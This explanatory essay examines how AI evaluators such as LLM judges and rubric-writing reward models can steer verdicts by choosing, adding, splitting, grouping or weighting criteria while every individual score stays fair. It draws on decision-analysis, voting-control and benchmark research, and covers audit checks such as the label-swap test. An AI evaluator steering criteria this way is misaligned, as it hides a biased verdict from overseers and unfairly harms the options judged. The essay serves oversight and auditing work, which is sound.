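# How AI evaluators can steer verdicts through the choice of criteria

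## How an evaluator turns criteria into a verdict

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is the branch of operations research that studies how to compare options that differ in several respects. Public bodies use it to rank road routes and policy proposals, and firms use it to choose software. Its vocabulary also suits language models that act as evaluators. AI developers now have these models grade other models' answers, supply the reward signal in training and recommend decisions, and in many of these systems a model also writes the criteria. An evaluator that controls the criteria can reach a biased verdict even when every score it gives is fair.

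### Options, criteria and the additive model

An *option* is one of the things being compared, such as a bid, a job candidate or a model's answer. A *criterion* is something the evaluator compares and scores options on, such as price. A *score* is a number for how well an option does on one criterion, and a *weight* is a number for how much that criterion counts in the total. The *candidate criteria* are the relevant criteria the evaluator could choose from, and the *criteria set* contains the ones it uses.

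When a large language model does the scoring or comparing, researchers call it an *LLM judge*. The written list of criteria it applies, sometimes with weights, is a *rubric*, a term from educational testing. In their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect a rubric's criteria to be explicit, clearly structured, divided into independent units, and separately checkable by different evaluators.

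Scores and weights still have to become a verdict. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) treats the additive model as the standard way to do this. The total for an option *a* is

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ(a)

where vⱼ(a) is the option's score on criterion j and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The option with the highest total wins.

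Because the model adds scores, a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. A buyer who regards weak security as disqualifying should set a minimum security score and drop the bids below it before adding scores. The model also requires the trade-off between any two criteria to stay the same whatever the level of a third. If a buyer cannot say what faster delivery is worth without first knowing how good the support is, that condition probably isn't met, and the guide recommends reviewing the criteria before trying a more complicated formula.

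### Three suppliers

Suppose a company has bids from three suppliers, A, B and C. It scores each bid from 0 to 10 on six criteria. A higher score is always better, so a low price earns a high score. Nobody disputes the scores.

| Criterion | A | B | C | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 8 | 5 | 6 | +3 |
| Delivery time | 7 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Security | 6 | 9 | 7 | −3 |
| Ease of use | 5 | 8 | 6 | −3 |
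| Support | 7 | 6 | 6 | +1 |
| Track record | 8 | 5 | 6 | +3 |
| Total | 41 | 39 | 36 | +2 |

Weighting the six criteria equally, at 1/6 each, gives V(A) = 6.83, V(B) = 6.50 and V(C) = 6.00, so A wins. The plain sums give the same order and are easier to follow.

The right-hand column shows where the win comes from. Under the additive model the gap between two options is the weighted sum of their gaps on the single criteria:

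V(A) − V(B) = Σⱼ wⱼ[vⱼ(A) − vⱼ(B)]

Price, delivery time, support and track record together put A ahead by 8 points. Security and ease of use together put B ahead by 6, so A leads by 2 points overall.

Now suppose the company compares the bids only on price, delivery time, security and ease of use. B gets 28, A gets 26 and C gets 24. A had scored 4 points more than B on support and track record combined, so dropping those criteria turns its 2-point win into a 2-point loss, even though no individual score has changed. The shorter list doesn't look odd either, since a buyer could defend all four criteria to a board.

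Apart from the scores, four choices shape a total:

1. Which criteria enter. Leaving a criterion out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, except that a weight of zero would be there for everyone to see.
2. How finely the evaluator divides them. The guide's own example splits transport connectivity into road, rail and air. The company could likewise split security into data security and physical security, and if every row still had the same weight, security would count twice.
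3. What scale turns performance into a score. In the guide's example of a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. The ends of the scale are open to choice as well: they can be the best and worst bids received, or the best and worst results that the buyer cares about.
4. What weights the criteria get. A weight properly measures what it is worth to move from the bottom of a scale to the top. Safety may be very important in general and still deserve a low weight, if the options hardly differ on it.

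The weights alone can decide which option wins. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, works through an example with four policy options and scores from 0 to 100. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent, policy A beats policy C by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent, C beats A by 83 to 82.5. The example also contains a discrepancy, apparently by accident. The table of agreed scores gives policy C 40 points on the first criterion, but the later tables give it 80. At 40, C would have lost under both sets of weights. A reader can find a wrong score like this by comparing the tables, but can't detect a change of weights as an error because it isn't one.

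### Steering

*Steering* occurs when the choice of criteria depends on which option they favour, whether or not anyone intends it. Identifying it therefore means considering what would have happened in a slightly different case, as the suppliers example illustrates.

Suppose the company's evaluator leans towards B, perhaps because B is the present supplier, and uses the list of four criteria, on which B wins. If A's and B's scores were swapped, an evaluator that had chosen the four criteria for reasons unconnected with B would keep them, and A would win by 28 to 26. An evaluator that steers towards B would bring back support and track record, and B would still win, by 41 to 39.

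This can happen without anyone planning it, and the result for the losing bidder is the same as if someone had rigged the list of criteria on purpose. A manager who likes B may sincerely come to feel that B's strengths are what matter in a supplier. A language model may have picked up a similar habit in training.

Honest disagreement about values can look the same as steering from outside. A hospital may choose B because it cares far more about security than a stationery shop does. If the hospital would apply the same criteria and weights whichever supplier it favoured, it is not steering, even if other people think its priorities are mistaken. The same holds for conventions. The Government Analysis Function leaves cost out of the criteria and weighs it against the total benefit afterwards. On the five remaining criteria, B leads A by 34 to 33, and A's better price must still be weighed against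 that one point. This convention changes which supplier leads on points, but it is a legitimate method that officials are supposed to follow in every appraisal, whichever supplier benefits.

An auditor cannot tell these cases apart by checking the scores one by one. All twelve scores in the comparison on four criteria also appear in the comparison on six, and an auditor who verifies each of them against the bids will find no mistake in either. This check takes the criteria as given, but steering happens earlier, when the evaluator chooses them. Inspecting each criterion separately helps little more, since all four are relevant. A rubric chosen to steer the verdict can even have every property that Chen and colleagues expect of a rubric, because none of those properties concerns how the criteria were chosen.

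An auditor with the full list of candidate criteria can notice that support and track record are missing and ask why, but there may be a good reason for leaving them out. To establish steering, the auditor needs to know what the evaluator would have done with different options, which a single finished comparison does not show. This is why there is interest in checks such as the label-swap test, which involves swapping only the identities attached to the options and seeing whether the criteria change.

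### Where AI systems choose criteria

People used to write most rubrics, and for some high-stakes subjects they still do. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues, who report those figures, say the cost of such work is the direct motive for having models write criteria instead. By 2026 this practice was common enough for the large cloud companies to sell it, though that does not show how good the results are.

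Google Cloud recommends "adaptive rubrics" to customers of its evaluation service. The service reads each prompt, writes pass-or-fail tests for it, and checks the responses against them. In the company's example, the prompt asks for an optimistic summary of an article in four sentences. The rubric has three tests, and a response that fails only the optimism test gets 66.7 percent. This pass rate is the additive model with equal weights and scores of 0 or 1. Customers can use the pass rate to choose between two AI models.

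*Rubric Based Judge*, a product documentation page from Amazon Web Services, describes a model that writes criteria for each prompt, gives each criterion a weight, scores two responses and reports a weighted total for both. One sample criterion, whether a response includes a check that a price is positive, has a weight of 0.3. The final verdict comes from a separate statement by the judge of which response it prefers, so it can in principle disagree with the weighted totals. An overseer who reads only the criteria and scores may therefore not see the basis of the judge's decision.

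The choice of criteria matters more in training. Reinforcement learning gives a model a number, the reward, for each answer it produces, and shifts the model towards answers that earn high rewards. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric version of that reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores, the same formula that ranked the suppliers. Skewed criteria in a purchase lose one bidder one contract, but a model trained on skewed criteria learns to satisfy them and keeps doing so in later answers.

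The model being trained can do part of the evaluator's job. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, describes using rubrics to train on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The network that produces the answers also judges them. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also researches and writes the rubrics that determine its reward.

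What a model sees when it writes the criteria is important for steering. Several methods show it a preferred and a rejected answer and ask for criteria that separate the two. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, say this is likely to cause "response-induced bias", in which the criteria are skewed towards the answers shown and may miss a requirement that all of those answers meet or all of them fail. A generator trained on such rubrics may inherit the bias even if it later sees only the task. Their system, ReVeR, derives the criteria from the instruction alone and applies the same rubric to every answer. It sorts the criteria into hard rules and graded principles, and no amount of credit on the principles can outweigh one hard rule, so deciding which requirements are hard rules is a way of choosing weights.

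Hiding the answers from the generator does not by itself stop its criteria from depending on the favoured answer. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes rubrics for emotional-support conversations from the dialogue alone, but its training reward is higher when the rubric favours the reply that people preferred. This is deliberate, because the researchers want rubrics that match human preferences. Whether it does harm depends on why people preferred those replies. If they liked the flattery, a generator could learn to write respectable criteria that flattering replies happen to satisfy. Liu and Wang tried a similar reward on their own generator and found that it picked the preferred answer more often, while its rubrics moved further from those of experts.

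Decision support is the closest match to the example of the company with three bids. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) had language models carry out a whole multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) on legal problems. They used the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights by comparing criteria in pairs. In one version, separate agents, each a language model with its own instructions, write the criteria, weight them and score the alternatives. The alternative with the highest weighted sum wins. The best arrangement raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini from 73.3 to 81.7 percent, though two of the smaller models did worse when they had to follow the method. All of these models are old now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The order of the steps is of more lasting interest, because the first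 agent receives the question, the full list of alternatives and a summary of how each one bears on the decision before it writes any criteria.

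## Leaving criteria out and adding new ones

Leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Each criterion is either in or out, so k candidate criteria allow 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets. That makes 63 sets for the six criteria in the example, 1,023 for ten and just over a million for twenty.

### How many sets each supplier wins

Sixty-three sets are few enough to check all of them. With equal weights, A wins 38, B wins 20, the two tie on 5, and C wins none.

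| Number of criteria used | Possible sets | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 63 | 38 | 20 | 5 |

These counts come out as they do because A is 3 points ahead of B on both price and track record, while B is 3 points ahead of A on both security and ease of use. The supplier with more of its two strong criteria in the set wins. A also leads by one point each on delivery time and support, but this matters only when the strong criteria cancel out. Someone who wants B to win therefore needs a reason to leave out either price or track record, since either omission alone puts B ahead by a point.

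An instruction to use exactly four criteria would do little to stop an evaluator from steering the verdict towards B. Five of the fifteen possible sets favour B, including the company's shorter list.

The score of 38 to 20 shows that the verdict for A is sensitive to the choice of criteria, but it isn't the probability that A is the better supplier. The count treats all sets as equally sensible, so a comparison on support alone counts for as much as a comparison on all six criteria. (The acceptability index makes a similar count over weightings instead of sets.)

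### What no choice of weights can do

An evaluator with full control over the weights still faces some limits. The first is that a bid can never win alone if another bid, B, matches or beats it on every criterion. No weight is negative, so B's total is at least as high under any weights. The dominated bid can tie with B if all the weight falls on criteria where the two are equal.

None of the three suppliers dominates another on the full list of criteria, but leaving some out can change that. A beats B on price, delivery time, support and track record, so an evaluator that used only those four could truthfully write that A was better in every respect considered.

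C cannot win under any weighting of the six criteria. This limit is less obvious because no single bid dominates C, which beats A on security and ease of use and B on price and track record. Comparing C with a mixture of A and B shows why it cannot win. A mixture gives each option a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and its score on each criterion is the average of the options' scores weighted by those shares. The mixture is only a tool for the calculation, since nobody can award a contract to it.

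| Criterion | Half A, half B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 6.5 | 6 |
| Delivery time | 6.5 | 5 |
| Security | 7.5 | 7 |
| Ease of use | 6.5 | 6 |
| Support | 6.5 | 6 |
| Track record | 6.5 | 6 |

The mixture beats C on every criterion, so its total is higher than C's whatever the weights. Its total is also the average of A's and B's totals, so at least one of those must be higher than C's.

An option is potentially optimal if it comes first or ties for first under some choice of weights. This is true exactly when no mixture of the other options is strictly better on every criterion. The argument about C shows that an option is not potentially optimal if such a mixture exists. For the other half, suppose that no such mixture exists. For each mixture, subtract the option's score from the mixture's score on every criterion, and plot the differences as a point in a space with one axis per criterion.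 These points form a convex set that doesn't overlap the region where all the differences are positive, so a flat surface can separate the set from that region. The direction perpendicular to the surface, rescaled so that its components sum to 1, is a set of weights under which no other option has a higher total.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) uses the same separation argument to prove a game-theoretic version of this result. A player's move is never a best response exactly when some mixture of the player's other moves is strictly better whatever the opponent does. Options correspond to the player's moves, criteria to the opponent's moves, and weights to the probabilities of the opponent's moves.

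A linear program, which finds the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints, can run the test. For an option a, it looks for shares λᵢ of the other options i that solve this problem:

maximise t

subject to Σᵢ λᵢvⱼ(i) ≥ vⱼ(a) + t for every criterion j,

Σᵢ λᵢ = 1, and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here t is the smallest margin by which the mixture beats option a on any criterion. If the largest possible t is above zero, option a cannot come first; otherwise, it is potentially optimal. For C, the best mixture is half A and half B, which gives a t of 0.5.

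Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same best value. Here the dual finds the weights that bring an option closest to the leader, or put it furthest ahead of its rivals. One answer for C is to put half the weight on price and half on security, which gives A and B 7 points each and C 6.5. No other weighting gets C closer than half a point to the leader. *Computing the Equilibria of Bimatrix Games using Dominance Heuristics* describes a similar program for games, which also gives the opponent's probabilities when a move is not dominated. An overseer can use such a calculation to find a set of weights that would produce a verdict, or to learn that none exists.

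Engineers regard this limit as a defect. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) explains that, in design problems with several objectives, a weighted sum cannot find efficient designs that a mixture of other designs beats, even though a designer might want one of them. A sensible buyer might likewise prefer C, a balanced bid, but could not express that preference through weights. The buyer could instead require at least 6 points on both price and ease of use, which would rule out B, with 5 on price, and A, with 5 on ease of use. The limit on what weights can do therefore protects a verdict only if the evaluator must use the additive model.

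More criteria usually mean more possible winners. In *Minimality and comparison of sets of multi-attribute vectors*, Toffano and Wilson (2022) generated sets of 100 random options and counted how many were potentially optimal, given three random statements about which options a user preferred. The average rose from 4.37 with three criteria to 41.27 with eight. Adding preference statements lowered the average. With five criteria, it fell from 23.36 with no statements to 4.99 with fifteen. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, an earlier paper, also covers the case where prior statements narrow down the weights without fixing them. This matters to an overseer because a long list of candidate criteria gives the evaluator a lot of room to steer the verdict, and prior commitments about trade-offs reduce that room.

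### One new criterion

Suppose the evaluator adds a seventh criterion, local presence, on which A scores 4, B scores 6 and C scores 10. With equal weights, the totals become 45 for A, 45 for B and 46 for C. C, which could not win under any weighting of the original six criteria, now comes first. The mixture of half A and half B scores only 5 on local presence, so it no longer beats C on every criterion.

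Adding local presence also changes which option wins the most sets of criteria. Seven criteria allow 127 sets, 64 of which include local presence. C wins 52 of those 64 outright and ties for first on another 9. Over all 127 sets, C has 52 outright wins, A has 39 and B has 22. An auditor who tested the verdict for C by trying every subset of the seven criteria would conclude that C was the most robust choice, because those seven already include the added criterion.

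Adding criteria is more powerful than dropping or reweighting them. An option that is best on any one criterion is potentially optimal, because that criterion could be given all the weight. An evaluator who can add criteria can therefore make any option potentially optimal, even a dominated one, by adding one on which that option does best. With equal weights, the new criterion must also outweigh the option's existing deficit. C was 5 points behind A and 3 behind B, so to win it had to beat A by more than 5 points and B by more than 3 on the new criterion. On a scale from 0 to 10, no single criterion can overcome a deficit of 10 points or more.

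Local presence may be a good criterion. A company that needs engineers on site within the hour has reason to care about it, while a company buying software online has much less. The evaluator steered the verdict if it would have left local presence out had A been the local firm. An extra criterion may also attract less suspicion than a missing one, since a longer list looks more thorough.

### Criteria as voters

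Researchers in computational social choice, which uses the methods of computer science to study voting, have examined a closely related problem. If each criterion is treated as a voter who gives every option between 0 and 10 points, the additive model with equal weights becomes range voting, in which the option with the highest total wins. Leaving out a criterion is then equivalent to removing a voter.

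Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987), in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, asked whether the chairman of an election could make a favourite win by adding or deleting voters or candidates, and how much computation this would take. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, date the study of such "control" from the earlier paper's publication in 1992. A voting system is immune to a form of control if that control can never work. It is vulnerable if a chairman can always find out quickly whether the control will work, and resistant if finding out is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard problems that stays fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

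Bartholdi and colleagues found that adding or deleting voters is easy to plan under plurality voting, where each voter counts only for a first choice. It is hard to plan under Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every rival head to head, because a single voter can affect several of these contests at once. A criterion in the additive model can also affect several comparisons at once. For example, dropping price changes A's lead over B and its lead over C by different amounts.

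*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton, 2010) gives the results for range voting itself. Making a chosen option the sole winner by adding or deleting a limited number of voters is NP-hard. This follows from the same result for approval voting, which is range voting with scores of 0 and 1. Preventing an option from being the sole winner is easy, since only one rival has to catch up. The chairman can try each rival in turn, removing the voters who most favour the leader over that rival. In the suppliers example, A leads B by 2 points and 3 of A's points come from price, so deleting price is enough.

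Because the arithmetic is the same, both results hold for criteria with equal weights. So does the more reassuring result that, if the scores are fixed, adding options cannot turn a losing option into a winner.

The hardness result gives very little protection in practice. With ten criteria, a computer can try all 1,023 sets instantly, and it can easily try the roughly one million sets for twenty criteria too. Bartholdi and colleagues themselves noted that complete enumeration can handle cases of limited size, and that NP-hardness concerns the worst case and does not show that a typical election is hard to control. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) adds that several experimental studies found many election problems that are hard in theory quick to solve on practical instances.

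Many LLM judges compare exactly two answers, and with only two options even the theoretical barrier disappears. The evaluator can make one answer win by removing the criteria that most favour the other, which is the easy problem again.

An evaluator may also be willing to add or leave out more criteria than necessary. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, show that under approval voting a fast algorithm can find a set of voters to add or delete whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. They also show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a fundamentally better result unless P = NP. Their theorem covers scores of 0 and 1, so it applies to rubrics made of pass-or-fail tests, such as the ones Google Cloud generates, but it does not settle whether the same holds for scores from 0 to 10.

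If anything, an evaluator can steer a verdict more easily than a chairman can steer an election. Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the chairman knows every voter's preferences in advance, which they called possibly unrealistic. An LLM judge that scores the options itself does have the equivalent information, the options' scores on each criterion. An evaluator can also invent a criterion, whereas the chairman in the standard voting problem can add voters only from a fixed pool. And leaving out a criterion is a normal part of drawing up any comparison, unlike striking off a voter, which is obviously wrong.

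### Weights chosen to reach a target

Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis have studied this problem through weights. *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, considers a decision maker who sets weights dishonestly to obtain a desired ranking. It defines an option's ranking range as the best and worst positions the option can reach under any weights. To compute this range, each rival i is given a variable yᵢ that equals 1 if the rival outscores the option and 0 otherwise. The option's rank is then 1 + Σᵢ yᵢ, which an optimisation program minimises or maximises over all weights. A second program takes a target ranking and finds the weights that achieve it with the smallest total change from the original ones.

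They tried this on 50 universities and the six indicators of the Academic Ranking of World Universities, which include prizes won by staff, highly cited researchers and the number of papers published. Many universities could move a long way, and one could finish anywhere from 1st to 47th. Another, 7th under equal weights, rose to 2nd with weights of 0.167 on prizes won by alumni, 0.457 on prizes won by staff and 0.376 on performance per head. The other three indicators had a weight of zero, so manipulating the weights also left out criteria. A university in 18th place reached 8th when about three quarters of the weight went to the number of papers.

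However, only two of the 50 universities could reach first place. A university that leads on any indicator comes first when that indicator gets all the weight, so the leader on each indicator must be one of these two. Real options often vary less randomly than Toffano and Wilson's, and when a few are strong on nearly every criterion, an evaluator has few possible winners to choose from. Moving several options at once is even harder. Dong and colleagues found no weights that lifted four universities from 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th place to 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th.

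As a defence, the paper examines the ordered weighted average, which attaches weights to positions instead of criteria. The first weight applies to an option's best score, the second to its second-best score, and so on. In the paper's simulations, this narrowed the ranking ranges considerably, and the university that could range from 1st to 47th was confined to places 1 to 10. As I read the formula, it has a serious drawback for any buyer, because it cannot reflect that security matters more than support.

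The rule also doesn't protect against leaving criteria out. When all the positions have equal weight, it is just the ordinary average, and dropping support and track record still makes B win instead of A.

*Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) extends the analysis to groups whose members state their weights as intervals, and where getting members to revise those weights has a cost. Both papers assume a dishonest decision maker. Their calculations show which verdicts the weights can produce, but the ease of producing a verdict is not evidence that anyone intended it.

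### Comparisons that a few criteria decided

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) gives a real example of a few criteria dominating a total. Three university students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six by school students and 24 by four language models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the school students' essays 53.44, a gap of 18.35.

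Park and Han break the gap down by criterion, as the right-hand column of the suppliers table does for A's lead over B. Spelling and standard usage contributed 4.72 points and a suitable register 3.47, so 2 of the 16 criteria produced 44.7 percent of the gap. The model essays received the maximum for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students led on four criteria, with their largest lead, 3.06 points, on creative content.

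Removing spelling and register would still leave the models about 10 points ahead. The students' average also stayed the lowest when Park and Han weighted all 16 criteria equally, and when they weighted content, organisation and expression equally. But the students lead if the rubric keeps only creative content, creative expression, natural Korean phrasing and the handling of counterarguments. On those four criteria they average 11.28 points out of 30, while the best of the four models gets 9.67. A teacher could easily defend those criteria as what matters in an essay.

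This reversal is weaker evidence about the essays than it may look, because the three readers agreed poorly on creativity and phrasing, the sample is tiny, and the models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old. The study also doesn't show steering. The readers designed the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they gave expression half of the points, up from 10 out of 45 in the official framework they started from. But they also added the two creativity criteria, which helped the students.

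Leaderboards of AI models raise the same issue on a larger scale, since one that averages results over several benchmarks is an additive model with benchmarks as its criteria. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, traces the term "benchmark lottery" to 2021 work by Dehghani and colleagues on how rankings depend on the choice of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measured the effect by drawing test questions in different ways from a large pool. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. A model's ranks under two ways of drawing the questions differed to a statistically significant degree in 53.3 percent of cases in English and 54.4 percent in Korean. Individual models could change places even when the overall order of the leaderboard stayed similar.

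Even with a fixed set of questions, evaluators still have choices to make. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 models under 26 configurations of the software that presents the questions and scores the answers. Four models came first under at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. One of the four winners ranked 11th on the reference leaderboard. Its winning margin was so small that the exact order at the top could be due to chance, but it was a serious contender for first place under a scoring rule that common evaluation code uses by default.

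These results show how much room there is for selection, but provide little evidence of how often anyone exploits it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) warns that evaluators can cherry-pick both the benchmarks they report and the rival models they compare against, and that the danger is greater for loosely defined qualities such as "responsible" output. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) describes how to check a selection by ranking the models on the chosen datasets and comparing the result with their ranking on the full collection. This check can expose an unrepresentative subset but not a skewed collection, for the same reason that trying every subset of the seven criteria could not expose the addition of local presence.

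## Dividing, grouping and scaling criteria

An evaluator can also change a verdict without changing the topics it covers, by splitting one criterion into two, grouping several under one heading, or scoring them on a different scale. An overseer who compares the topics before and after will find none missing.

### Counting security twice

On the original six criteria, A won by 41 points to 39. If the company replaces security with two criteria, data protection and access control, and every supplier scores the same on each as it did on security, the result changes. With equal weights, B beats A by 48 to 47, and C gets 43.

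Splitting security into two criteria raised its share of the total weight from 16.7 percent (one criterion of six) to 28.6 percent (two of seven), and lowered the share of each of the other five to 14.3 percent. If the company had given each half of security a weight of 1/12 and left the others at 1/6, A would still have won, 6.83 to 6.50.

With equal weights, each extra row for a criterion adds the gap on that criterion to the difference between the totals. B leads by 3 points on security, so one extra security row turns its 2-point deficit into a 1-point lead. A's supporters could then split price into purchase price and running costs, which would put A back in front by 55 to 53. Merging criteria has the opposite effect. If the company combined price and track record into a single criterion called commercial strength, A would score 8 on it and B would score 5, and B would win by 34 to 33.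 Leaving out track record gives the same totals.

Dividing a criterion can be useful when a single score would hide differences between its parts. For example, a supplier may encrypt its data well but be careless about who has the passwords. Scoring these separately does not justify giving security more weight overall.

### How people weight the parts

In the example, the extra weight comes from the rule of equal weights. People who set weights by judgement could avoid it by giving each part less weight than the whole, but they usually don't reduce the weights enough. As a result, a criterion tends to gain total weight when someone divides it into parts, which MCDA researchers call *splitting bias*.

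In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) divided the same three broad objectives into three, four, five or six criteria and asked people to weight the criteria. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were spelled out in more detail. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from people's overall judgements. The researchers' explanation was that spelling out a criterion makes it easier to notice and bring to mind.

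Borcherding and von Winterfeldt (1988) also found splitting bias when they gave different groups of people differently divided criteria. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) lists five experiments on splitting, and the weights changed in all five when the researchers divided a criterion. Warnings do not reliably prevent the bias, since some people showed it after researchers had told them to avoid it.

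Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tested instruction and training in a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system. Most of the university students avoided the bias. Nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave to a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it, much as it does under the rule of equal weights in the suppliers example. The students' success may be weak evidence, because some of them treated the task as a calculation exercise aimed at keeping the bias small.

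Group averages can make the bias look more uniform than it is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights, because people who disagree cancel each other out. If every criterion's average weight is close to 1/n, where n is the number of criteria, then dividing one criterion will raise the average total weight of its parts, whatever each individual does. In an example from Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), a group gave one objective about half the weight on average when they weighted it as a whole, and 64 percent when they weighted its four parts. One member showed hardly any bias, giving it 77 percent as a whole and 79 percent in parts.

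The bias does exist in individuals, but Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it, and could change which criteria ranked highest. They suggest that the numbers people give mostly express a ranking, and only partly how strongly they prefer one thing to another. In Pöyhönen's example, the same person might give four criteria 10, 20, 40 and 70 points when the method starts with 10 for the least important, and 70, 80, 90 and 100 when it starts with 100 for the most important. The top criterion gets half the weight in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

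When an analyst derives weights from rankings, splitting a criterion can raise or lower its weight even if the buyer's opinions stay the same. Suppose a buyer's real weights for three criteria are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but the analyst records only the ranking and gives 3, 2 and 1 points. The top criterion then has a weight of 3/6, or 0.50, and the bottom one has 1/6, or about 0.17. If the analyst splits the top criterion into two parts worth 0.20 each, the parts rank third and fourth out of four. Together they earn 3 points out of 10, so the criterion's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.30. If the analyst splits the bottom criterion instead, its parts also earn 3 points out of 10, and its weight rises from 0.17 to 0.30.

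An evaluator who wants to favour B therefore can't be sure that dividing the security criterion will sway a particular person. It is certain to work only where a formula gives the criteria equal weights.

### Grouping under headings

Analysts with many criteria usually arrange them as a tree, with headings at the top and criteria below them. In hierarchical weighting, people first weight the headings, then weight the criteria under each heading, and the analyst multiplies the two. If a heading has 60 percent of the total weight and a criterion has half of the heading's weight, the criterion gets 30 percent overall. In non-hierarchical weighting, people compare all the lowest-level criteria directly.

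The choice of headings can change the winner even if people weight the headings equally and the criteria equally within each heading. Suppose the company groups price, delivery time, support and track record as commercial terms, and security and ease of use as product quality. Each heading gets half the weight, so each product criterion counts twice as much as each commercial one, and B wins. If the company instead uses three headings, with price on its own, product quality as before, and the rest under service, price gets a third of the weight and A wins.

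| Arrangement, with equal weights at each step | Weight of price | Weight of security | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six criteria, no headings | 1/6 | 1/6 | 6.83 | 6.50 |
| Security split, no headings | 1/7 | 2/7 | 6.71 | 6.86 |
| Two headings | 1/8 | 1/4 | 6.50 | 7.00 |
| Three headings | 1/3 | 1/6 | 6.94 | 6.39 |

Borcherding and von Winterfeldt found that a criterion gets more weight under hierarchical weighting when it is placed higher in the tree, and later experiments had similar results. This may be because people start from equal weights at each level and adjust too little, or because fewer criteria share the weight near the top.

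Headings that cover unequal numbers of criteria cause a related problem, which Marttunen and colleagues call the asymmetry bias. Suppose one heading covers two criteria and another covers five, and all seven are equally important. The second heading then needs 2.5 times the weight of the first, but few people would work that out before answering. If they weight the headings about equally, each of the five criteria gets less weight than each of the two. The asymmetry bias thus reduces the weight of each criterion under a crowded heading, while splitting bias increases the weight of the heading as a whole. Whether an evaluator gains by dividing a criterion therefore depends on how it collects the weights.

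### Evidence from 61 real cases

Most of these experiments used students and imaginary decisions. Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns in 61 environmental and energy cases, such as water management and power supply plans. The cases contained 230 weight profiles, each a set of weights from one person or averaged over a group. The trees had between 3 and 51 lowest-level criteria, and only five of the 61 had branches of equal size.

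The clearest support was for the asymmetry bias. The 23 cases with uneven trees and several profiles included 103 profiles. In 71 percent of these, criteria on the smallest branch had a higher average weight than criteria on the largest branch. In about a third of the profiles, the difference in weight roughly matched the difference in branch size, as it would if people had weighted the two branches equally regardless of how many criteria each contained.

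A second test is less convincing. In 20 profiles, the criterion with the highest weight did not belong to the heading with the highest weight, and in 17 of these it was on the smallest branch. But a criterion under a lighter heading can hardly have the highest weight unless it shares that heading's weight with few others, so arithmetic alone would produce much of this result. The paper's summary also presents the 85 percent (17 of 20) as a share of 65 profiles. Over all 65, the criterion with the highest weight was on the smallest branch in 42, or 65 percent.

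Longer lists of criteria had more even weights. The highest weight averaged 0.40 in trees with up to five criteria and 0.18 in trees with more than fifteen. This is partly unavoidable, since the weights must sum to 1. In three cases with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight least important ones together carried as much weight as the most important one. Many minor criteria can therefore outweigh the one the buyer cares about most.

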